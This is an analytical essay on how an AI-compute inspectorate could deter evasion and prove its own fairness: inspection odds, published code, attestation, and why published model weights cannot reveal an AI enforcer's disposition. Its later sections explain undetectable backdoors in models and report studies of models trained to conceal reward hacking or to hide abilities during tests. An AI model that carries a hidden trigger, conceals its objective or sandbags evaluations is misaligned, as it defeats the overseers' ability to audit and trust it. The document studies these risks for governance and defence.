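With 200 inspections a year among 5,000 sites, *p* is 4 per cent. If inspectors find nine in ten of the forbidden runs at the sites they visit, *pd* is 3.6 per cent. When the penalty is ten times the gain, deterrence requires a *pd* of 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent, so a calculating evader goes ahead. To deter evasion at every site, the inspectorate would need 506 inspections a year or a penalty of about 27 times the gain. But if a run lasts three months and leaves no evidence, only the inspections in those three months count, and *pd* falls to 0.9 per cent unless remote monitoring adds something.

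Under current AI laws, the detection rate needed to deter violations depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose a company saves $10 million by ignoring its duties under New York's law. The original bill allowed a $10 million penalty for a first violation, so the state would have had to catch more than half of such violations to deter them. The final version allows $1 million, which raises the figure to 91 per cent. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports EU fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion that saved €10 million would risk a fine of up to €600 million, and a detection rate of 1.7 per cent would be enough to deter it. The low rate helps because the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

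An enforcer that nobody can resist could set an enormous penalty *F*. But heavy penalties also fall on the innocent when inspectors err. Although the condition describes companies and governments with something to lose, heavy penalties don't deter the people Bostrom worried about most, who would cause a catastrophe even if they suffered greatly for it.

### Announcing where inspectors will go

If the inspectorate can't afford more visits, it can concentrate the ones it has. With a penalty ten times the gain, the choices look like this:

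| Inspections a year | Sites they cover | *pd* at those sites | Sites deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All 5,000 | 3.6% | None |
| 200 | An announced 1,000 | 18% | 1,000 |
| 200 | An announced 1,900 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 600 | All 5,000 | 10.8% | 5,000 |

If an inspectorate announces that all 200 of its inspections will fall on 1,000 named sites, it deters those sites and leaves the other 4,000 free to break the rules. Those 4,000 were not deterred before the announcement either, so the inspectorate loses nothing by making it. It could even extend the list to 1,900 sites and still deter them all.

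Lando and Shavell (2002) worked this out for tax audits in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*. In their example, a false claim gains a taxpayer $100 and the penalty is $1,000. The taxpayer keeps the $100 even when caught, so the break-even audit rate is 10 per cent instead of 9.1. If the tax authority audits 6 per cent of all taxpayers, the expected penalty is $60 and everyone cheats. If it instead audits 12 per cent of those whose surnames begin with A to M and nobody else, their expected penalty rises to $120, and that half of the population stops cheating.

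In general, if the budget is too small to apply the audit rate at which each auditor prevents the most harm to everyone, the authority should apply it to as many people as it can and ignore the rest. With a larger budget, everyone should face some risk of an audit, though not necessarily the same risk. The authority must also announce which people it will focus on. If people know that half the population faces audits but not which half, each of them expects the average rate of 6 per cent, and the advantage of focusing is lost.

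The main weakness, which Lando and Shavell acknowledge, is that people may move into the group that nobody audits. Taxpayers are unlikely to change their surnames to avoid an audit, but a developer can rent chips in another building. A single violation at an unlisted site might also be the catastrophe that the enforcer exists to prevent, whereas a tax office can tolerate some cheating. An announced list is therefore suitable only if the unlisted sites could not host a forbidden run, perhaps because they lack the power supply. Lando and Shavell add that focusing has no advantage if the authority can hire more inspectors at a constant cost.

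An enforcer should keep its inspection targets secret when it can make enough inspections to deter violations everywhere. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) explains this with the example of police trying to stop drivers from speeding. If police are so few that drivers would speed even without knowing where the patrols are, announcing the patrolled roads at least slows traffic on those roads. If there are enough patrols to make drivers cautious everywhere, announcing their locations removes most of that caution. Lazear applies the same reasoning to school exams, and would announce the exact requirements of a test to pupils who find learning hard, because the threat of being tested on anything would not get them to study. With 200 inspections, the inspectorate resembles the short-staffed police and should announce its destinations, but with 600 it should keep them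 secret.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that bursts of intense policing at arbitrary places or times can be part of an efficient strategy. One advantage of choosing crackdowns by lot is that nobody is permanently exempt. Random crackdowns suit brief offences, such as speeding. A training run that lasts for months would span several short crackdowns, so its owner would again face roughly the average risk, which is too low in this example.

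The law professors Lemos and Stein (2010) would target enforcement at the worst violators instead of a fixed group. Violators who know this try not to stand out, which exposes the next worst, and so on down the scale. Lemos and Stein call this a "cascaded retreat". The inspectorate could announce that it will visit the sites with the most unexplained electricity use. Nobody can escape that by moving to an unlisted building. But the method relies on a visible sign of guilt, and an evader with batteries can disguise its electricity use without giving up the run.

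### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

People can evade a predictable inspection by changing their behaviour only while it lasts. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) compared the punishments given to the two pupils in each of 41,803 incidents where schools suspended both. Schools punished low-scoring pupils more harshly than high-scoring ones throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially during the weeks of official tests, and only in the grades that sat them. The schools were apparently using suspensions to keep weak pupils out of the tests. Similarly, the operators of a data centre could pause a forbidden run for the day if they knew when inspectors were coming.

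An enforcer can hide the date and still publish how likely a visit is. This is the idea behind Stackelberg security games. The defender moves first by fixing the probability with which it will guard each target. The attacker learns the probabilities, though not where the guards will be on a given day, and then attacks wherever the expected gain is highest. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with two guards and four targets:

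| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Attacker's loss if guarded | Probability of a guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 2/3 |

Each probability is *g*/(*g* + *F*), the same fraction as in the inspection problem. The probabilities add up to two, so two guards are just enough to reduce the attacker's expected gain to zero at every target. Guarding every target half the time would also take two guards, but it would leave the fourth target worth attacking. The defender loses nothing by letting the attacker learn these probabilities, because no target is better to attack than another.

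Los Angeles International Airport was the first place to use such a game. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe software that scheduled vehicle checkpoints there from August 2007 and dog patrols from that November. The police had previously run each checkpoint on alternate days, a pattern an observer could learn within a week. The software factored in several types of attacker and how much damage an attack by each route could do. It then calculated the best odds for each possible schedule and used them to draw each day's schedule at random.

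In the researchers' calculations, three dog teams on weighted schedules did better than six that chose terminals with equal probability. That comparison uses the same assumed payoffs that the software optimises, so it is weak evidence about real attackers. Police made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, typically of people with weapons in their cars, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Attacks on airports are so rare that a fair test would be hard to design. Even without such a test, the US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and wildlife rangers later used the approach, according to Sinha and colleagues.

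The airport did not adopt the method for the sake of openness. Pita and colleagues call the number of attacker types confidential, although they give it as four elsewhere in the same paper. The slip should do little harm, because the method assumes that attackers will learn the odds by watching. The method follows Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is known, and the key here is the day's random draw.

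A large country would soon notice serious bias in its inspections by adding up the published odds for its own sites and comparing the total with the visits it received. A country with only 25 sites should expect one visit a year, but it would get three or more about one year in thirteen by luck alone, so it would need to keep count for years or pool its figures with other countries. Exceptions to the random draw could also introduce bias. Officers in Los Angeles could force or forbid a checkpoint when they had special information, and the software warned them if they strayed too far from the odds but did not stop them. An inspectorate needs a similar power to follow up tips. It should publish how often it uses that power and in which countries, and it can use cryptographic commitments to prove that the remaining draws were fair.

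### Exact rules and vague standards

The inspectorate could avoid crowding by having no numerical threshold. Its mandate might forbid "unreasonably dangerous" training and leave inspectors to judge each case. Lawyers call this a standard, as opposed to a rule. Without a fixed threshold, an evader can't plan a run to fall just below it, and an inspector can stop a dangerous run of 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations that a rule would allow.

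Honest developers suffer when they don't know the exact limit. If they believe it lies somewhere between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup>, the cautious ones stop at 10<sup>23</sup> and abandon work that might have been lawful, while bold ones carry on. Critics of vague laws commonly object that they fail to give fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before it punishes them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original AI bill, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later amendments included the revenue test, which uses a number that accountants already check.

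Vague rules also let officials pick on people they dislike. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida vagrancy ordinance that covered "rogues and vagabonds" and "habitual loafers". Police had used it to arrest two black men and two white women for "prowling by auto" while they were driving together on a main road. The officers denied that race played any part, and the ordinance was so broad that this was hard to disprove. If the inspectorate closes a newspaper's data centre for "unreasonably dangerous" training, critics can only offer a different opinion, but if it has published a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> and the site's records show a run of 10<sup>22</sup>, they can prove that the inspectorate broke its own rules.

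The EU combines the two approaches. The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out a presumption that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations belongs in the strictest category. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can add models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A provider therefore can't be sure of avoiding the category by keeping a training run just under the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

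Under this approach, the inspectorate would use a numerical threshold to decide who must submit to examination, then judge the danger to decide what happens next. Its power to act below the threshold is the most open to abuse, because it brings back the discretion that the threshold removed. In the EU, the Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means, but no court could force a global enforcer to obey. The enforcer's mandate should therefore at least require it to publish its reasons each time it acts below the threshold, and to let the developer continue if it finds no danger.

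## What outsiders can learn from published source code

The inspectorate's software reads the meters in 5,000 data centres, estimates the size of each training run and flags suspicious sites. A published threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations has little effect if this software applies a different one. If the inspectorate published the source code, outsiders could search it for a bias or a hidden exception instead of inferring one from years of inspection figures. Their chances of finding one would depend on how the programmers wrote the code and on whether the inspectorate runs the version it published.

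### Reading a program and running it

Reviewers can read a program's code (static analysis) or run it and compare its inputs with its outputs (dynamic testing). *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why the two work best together. Suppose one line of the inspectorate's code flags every unlicensed run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A reader can see that the program treats all smaller runs alike, so a tester needs to try only a few runs on each side of the threshold.

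A tester without the code has to guess which inputs to try. An insider could add a backdoor that suppresses the alert whenever a site's report contains one particular 64-bit number. Someone reading the code might spot this in an afternoon, while trying every possible number at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

Outsiders who read published source code might still miss malicious behaviour. Kroll and colleagues mention the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide such behaviour, such as miscounting votes, in code that looks innocent to other programmers. Readers can also miss the effects of a program's environment, because the same line of code can behave differently at another time of day or with another version of some shared software.

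No one can build a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever order an unlawful closure. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another will finish or run for ever, and H. G. Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. An opponent could make any proposed checker give a wrong answer by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code, orders an unlawful closure if the checker passes it, and does nothing if the checker flags it.

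This result rules out a checker that works on all programs, but engineers can still write a particular program so that a computer can prove something about it for every possible input. Aerospace engineers use such techniques to ensure that guidance software never crashes. "Never abuses its power" is too vague to prove, but the inspectorate could prove a precise property, such as that its software never flags a run that it measures below 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

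Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that opacity is always somebody's choice, because the people who deploy a system must have had some reason to think it adequate and can be made to state that reason. He calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. On this view, an enforcer can't excuse itself by saying its software is too complicated to explain.

### The argument against relying on source code

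Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Disclosure may be unnecessary because cryptography can prove that an agency applied one fixed rule to everybody without revealing the rule. Even when the code is public, reviewers miss faults, and the agency may change its software before anyone has finished analysing the old version. A person selected for a check also can't tell from the code whether the agency used it in her case or an official singled her out.

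Random selection makes that last problem worse. A country with 25 sites, for example, gets three or more inspections by chance in about one year in thirteen. An official who wants to harass that country can run the published program, unaltered, until it selects three or more of the country's sites, which would take about 13 attempts on average and only a few seconds. A reviewer who later examined the code and the list of sites would find nothing wrong.

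The paper accepts that transparency often helps but argues against relying on disclosure alone. Welfare agencies that score their clients are a good test, because reporters and campaigners have obtained much more material from some than from others.

### Welfare scores in Rotterdam, France and Sweden

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year, and some investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe for the material behind such systems, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model.

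Rotterdam first sent the reporters the code that had trained the model, with a list of the variables and their importance. They learned that the model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on appearance. As with any learned model, they could tell little from the training code about how a given person would score. The code included a script for testing whether certain groups received too many high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the French agency had never audited its own model for bias.

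To measure the bias, the reporters needed the model file, which took a year to obtain, and the records it was trained on. Rotterdam refused to release the records on privacy grounds but had accidentally left them in the source code of a web page of charts. The reporters made copies of the records, changed one trait for everyone in each copy, and used the model to score them all. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Migrant mothers were flagged more than five times as often as single Dutch men.

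The reporters never learned which people had broken the rules, so they could not test whether Rotterdam's model was wrong about some groups more often than others. They were also too late to stop the model, because the city had suspended it in 2021 after finding bias in its own tests that it could not remove. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) reports that a full public account of the model came six years after it was introduced.

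France's family-benefit agency, CNAF, uses a formula simple enough for outsiders to interpret from the code alone. Every month CNAF scores more than 13 million households for the risk that it has overpaid them. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the formula gave each characteristic a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, added these up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, in which a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by *e<sup>b</sup>*. The highest coefficient therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise an estimated risk of 10 per cent to 21 per cent.

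La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* describes how the digital-rights group fought for months to get the code of two retired versions of CNAF's scoring algorithm, used between 2010 and 2018, and then published it. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised a household's score. Receiving a disability benefit while working was among the characteristics that affected the score most. Anyone with the published coefficients could explain a household's score, although a former director of the agency had called the algorithm "the opposite of discrimination" because "no one can explain why a file is targeted".

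Fifteen organisations, later joined by ten more, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of its current model, with the weight of every variable. CNAF said in *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) that it had left out nationality, gender, address and records of how people used its website. Earlier versions had counted how often people logged in. Public criticism probably contributed to these changes, although a reform of income declarations had forced CNAF to redesign the model anyway.

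The agency's openness had limits. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief for the plaintiffs, CNAF was still defending the code's secrecy in court five days after publishing it, and did not mention the publication. In February the plaintiffs still had not seen the version in use when they sued.

The plaintiffs also relied on two documents containing information that was not in the code. An internal CNAF study found that recipients of several benefits, including income support and an allowance for disabled children, were over-represented among the top 5 per cent of scores. CNAF disputed the study's reliability. It acknowledged that its targeting is built in a way that falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones, but said that choosing files at random or by the largest payments would put a different pressure on some groups. The second document,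 the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, recorded that officials check nearly every file in the top 1 per cent. CNAF stresses that a person decides whether to check a file, but for the highest scores that decision seems close to automatic. Nobody could have learned this from the code, which only calculates the score, and the campaign group ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) argues that "transparency alone is not enough".

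The Swedish Social Insurance Agency refused to publish its code. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* quotes its reason, that revealing how the system works "could enable individuals to bypass detection". This is a serious argument for withholding some facts. The French code shows that correcting a pre-filled income figure downwards raises a person's score, depending on the number and size of the corrections. A cheat who reads the code can make fewer and smaller corrections. But knowing that a model tends to flag women doesn't help anyone avoid a check.

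The agency made no such distinction. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the agency would not say how many people the model had flagged, and it once refused to provide figures that it had already published in its annual reports. It also counted any claim with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating whether the parent meant to cheat. A four-day threshold would have cut the estimated share of intentional cases among claims with mistakes from nearly a quarter to about 6 per cent. When asked to justify the two-day rule, the agency again said that the answer would help fraudsters.

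The reporters found bias without the code. The agency's supervisor gave them the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017 into parents who had claimed for time off with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of these parents and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random, so the random group showed how common mistakes were. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more than 1.5 times as often. It selected people of foreign background about 2.5 times as often as others, but that figure is harder to interpret because the model was also right about them 1.2 times as often. The agency stopped using the model during an official inspection in 2025, saying it wanted to check whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law.

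The Swedish case supports the claim that outsiders do not always need the code, and in Rotterdam the code alone was not enough. In France, though, the code was the best possible evidence of which traits the agency penalised. An inspectorate could publish a comparison like the Swedish one every year, with its findings at randomly chosen sites beside those at sites its software selected. Critics could then look for bias, while evaders would learn little about how the software works.

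### Faults that survived publication

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free library that hundreds of thousands of web servers used to encrypt traffic. A computer could send a server a short message and ask for it back, to confirm the connection still worked. The message included a figure for its length, and the server didn't check that the figure was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and keys.

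The technology scholar danah boyd (2016) concludes from the Heartbleed bug that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, she points out that the bug entered the public code in 2011 and that nobody identified it until 2014, although thousands of capable computer scientists worked with the code and many businesses needed it to be secure. One bug is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Outsiders did eventually find Heartbleed, and anyone could check the repair, whereas the deliberate weakness in the secret TETRA radio cipher lasted about ten times as long.

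Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006, is a more troubling example. Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys, so anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The standard specified two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is impractical. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, computes *sQ*, and outputs most of the digits of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of *sP*.

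Now suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. From a single output, this person can recover *sQ* by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then multiply by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the generator's next internal number, and with it every later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They could show that a backdoor was possible but not that anyone held *d*, because the standard was entirely public except for the origin of the two points. NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC until 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents implicated the NSA. In 2012, intruders exploited the same weakness in Juniper Networks firewalls by replacing the company's own *Q* with another, and the company did not disclose the tampering until 2015.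 A biased enforcer could hide a preference in an unexplained constant in much the same way, so an enforcer should publish how it derived each constant along with its code.

The attack on xz, a free compression library on most Linux computers, exploited the way volunteers maintain public code. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing helpful changes in 2021 and gradually won the authority to publish new versions. In February 2024 Jia Tan released one with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take control of many servers. The malicious program was stored in the public repository, disguised as test files. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, so people who read only the repository would not see them.

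Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in xz about a month later because logins on his test machine took half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached only test versions and a few frequently updated editions of Linux. Open code let Freund trace the delay to its cause, but he had not been reviewing xz, and he might have missed a backdoor that slowed logins less.

### From published code to the running machine

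Reviewers read source code, but computers run a binary, which a program called a compiler translates from the source. In a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor when it translates the login program, and adds the code for this trick when it translates a new compiler. The source code of both programs would look clean. A dishonest enforcer could deceive reviewers more simply, by publishing flawless code and installing different software.

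Reproducible builds partly close this gap. Programmers remove accidental differences, such as time stamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary. Outsiders can then compare its fingerprint, a short string calculated from the file, with that of the official version. If organisations in ten countries compile the inspectorate's program and all get the official fingerprint, the inspectorate has almost certainly not altered the binary, unless someone has corrupted the tools they all share. This check can't catch a fault in the source itself, such as Heartbleed. It would have exposed the xz backdoor only if people had compiled the code in the repository and compared the result with the packaged release.

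Even if the published binary is correct, the machine may be running a different one. Hardware attestation is meant to show which binary is running. When the machine starts, a chip takes a fingerprint of the software the machine loads and signs the fingerprint with a key built in by the manufacturer. Someone far away can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published one.

Apple combined attestation with public disclosure in Private Cloud Compute, a service announced in June 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the fingerprint of each release in a public log that it can't alter unnoticed, and lets researchers inspect the software. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to a logged release can read it, which protects the data from servers running unlisted software as well as letting experts check the code. Meters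 in data centres could likewise be designed to stop sending readings to an inspectorate that had changed its program without notice.

Apple's arrangement still requires a good deal of trust in Apple. The company has published source code for only some security-critical parts, so researchers must study the rest as binaries. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to make the software available, so a phone may rely on software that no outsider has yet examined. Because Apple both designs the chips and runs the servers, attestation protects users against a rogue employee better than against a decision by the company itself.

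The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company described TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with recent Intel processors. With such a key, a server's owner can produce a valid certificate that the machine is running the published program when it is running a different one. The attack also affected AMD processors. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its processors will resist this kind of physical tampering.

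A bank that rents servers can partly rely on the cloud company's guards to keep attackers away from the hardware. An enforcer's critics have no such protection, because the enforcer they want to check owns the building. Attestation would be more convincing if several states with competing interests jointly guarded the enforcer's servers and tested chips from different manufacturers.

### Code as a promise

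If outsiders could be sure which program the enforcer was running, they could also treat it as a promise about what the enforcer would do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which considers players who choose programs to act for them and let those programs read each other before acting.

Suppose a state must decide whether to open its data centres to the inspectorate's sensors, and the inspectorate whether to protect the trade secrets it finds there. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each does better by cheating. Now suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other side's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. They cooperate and get 3 each.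 A side that submits any other program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

Requiring identical programs is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. But Turing's and Rice's results mean that no program can predict every opponent. Such a program will cheat an opponent whose code is too obscure for it to prove anything about, which gives each side a reason to write code that others can analyse.

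Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that uses simulation instead of proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. The occasional unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program that always cheats against this one gets 5 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1 + 4ε. If ε is 5 per cent, cheating earns 1.2, much less than the 3 from cooperating.

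These results assume that each program makes the whole decision. If the inspectorate's director can overrule the software and sell the trade secrets, the state learns little by reading the code. Similarly, CNAF's published formula is limited as a promise, because officials can consider other information when they decide whom to check.

The program must also stay the same between the reading and the decision. If the inspectorate can replace it as soon as the state has opened its data centres, even an openly announced change comes too late. A rule keeping the old code in force for 90 days after any announcement would give the state time to withdraw its cooperation, provided attestation or another check showed that the inspectorate was obeying the rule.

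The state must also be able to refuse, because the risk of its payoff dropping from 3 to 1 is what deters the inspectorate from cheating. If the inspectorate could install its sensors by force, it would get its payoff of 5 whatever the state's program did, and would gain nothing by running a program that carried out its commitments.

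## Why published model weights do not reveal how an AI enforcer will act

The inspectorate might replace its hand-written software with an AI model that reads meter data, staffing records and site reports and decides which data centres look suspicious. Outsiders would then learn very little from the source code. It would only describe how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and many unrelated models could run on the same code. These models differ in their weights, the numbers learned in training. If the inspectorate published its weights, outsiders could run the model as often as they liked, but they still couldn't read its disposition from the weights, meaning what it would do in every situation it could meet, including rare ones nobody has tested.

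### Reading weights

A typical unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive. Given inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, it passes on 0.4. Large models repeat this step billions of times, with each unit feeding many others. Llama 3.3, a language model that appears in several of the audits below, has 70 billion weights, which would take a person about 2,200 years to read at one per second.

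The larger difficulty is that nobody wrote the weights to express rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, whereas AI systems learn their behaviour from patterns in training data. A programmer who wants to flag runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations writes a line containing that number, but a trained model might follow the same rule without any single weight, or any obvious group of weights, corresponding to it.

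A three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in November 2026 compared weights that encode a written plan with weights that come from training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra set all but 815 of the 20,486 weights to zero. Two AI models then independently translated the network into ordinary code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried.

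The researchers also trained networks on new games in the usual way and gave Astra only the weights. It generally worked out where things were on the board but not how the game worked. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to use a separate action to hit the mole. Goworek and colleagues note that an audit would need to catch this kind of behaviour. An enforcer's model could easily be a million times larger than these networks.

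Outsiders could test the model instead of reading it. If they draw *n* situations at random and see no abuse, they can be 95 per cent confident that abuse occurs in fewer than about 3/*n* of such situations, or about three in a million after a million clean tests. But this bound applies only to situations like the ones they drew. A model that misbehaves when a report contains one particular phrase could pass all million tests, like the program whose backdoor responds to a single number. Unlike with that program, nobody can find the trigger by reading the code.

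### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no practical search would find. It gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can get an application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. To everyone else the model looks honest. If an AI enforcer had such a backdoor, a laboratory that the inspectorate favoured could use the key to adjust a few digits in its reports and avoid inspection.

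The definition of "undetectable" compares an honestly trained model *h* with a backdoored model *h′*. Let *A* be any test that runs in a practical amount of time and outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the security setting *n* grows. An auditor who has an even chance of receiving either model will then identify it correctly barely more than half the time. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for tests that can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box undetectability means that it holds even for tests that receive the complete model, weights included.

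| Guarantee | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| White-box | Models that use random Fourier features, a fixed layer of random numbers followed by a trained part | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| White-box | Networks with a single hidden layer of random units | Finding a faint pattern in a few dimensions of noisy data (sparse PCA) is hard |

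The white-box guarantees hold even if the auditor also receives the training data and the random numbers used in training. The lattice assumption looks sound for now. Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on some structured lattices in November 2026. But according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the company found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the theory of undetectable backdoors relies on.

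If an enforcer keeps its weights private and lets outsiders test the model only by querying it, they can never rule out a backdoor, because the black-box result covers every classifier. Publishing the weights helps somewhat, since the proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from people who have the weights cover only some kinds of model.

### How far the theory reaches

Nobody has proved that a trainer can hide an undetectable backdoor in every large model. The 2022 white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution gives a precise meaning to the claim that a backdoored model looks like an honestly trained one. The weights of a large trained model follow no known distribution, so they can't be compared with a standard of this kind.

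*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) has since extended one of the white-box results to image classifiers that are already trained. Other work also covers language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for certain deep networks, that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a model with a backdoor from one without. If the first layer condenses *n* inputs into *m* numbers, the auditor's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs and 100 numbers, that is about 1 per cent. The backdoor's key lets its holder create very different inputs that the model processes as if they were alike, so a forbidden training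 run might pass for a harmless one. Large language models do not fit the proof's assumptions, which are that the first layer has random weights that training never changes, the later layers neither greatly exaggerate nor greatly flatten differences, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them in the 2022 construction that uses Fourier features. That backdoor is undetectable, but people without the key can fool the model at least as well as the person who has it.

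*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives contrary evidence for an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of some training examples. The training process must learn the trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the trigger too, so any trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

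The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and there may be none if the attacker is saving it for a single occasion. Kaneko's result also does not cover attackers who tamper with the randomness of training or write the weights directly. An outside saboteur may be able to tamper only with the training data, but the enforcer controls the whole training process. The result therefore protects an honest enforcer from saboteurs better than it protects the public from a dishonest enforcer.

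### What audits achieve

Most planted behaviours are much cruder than these constructions, and auditors often find them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But in a British exercise, also in 2025, models had learned to hide their abilities during tests, and none of the ten detection methods tried reliably identified them.

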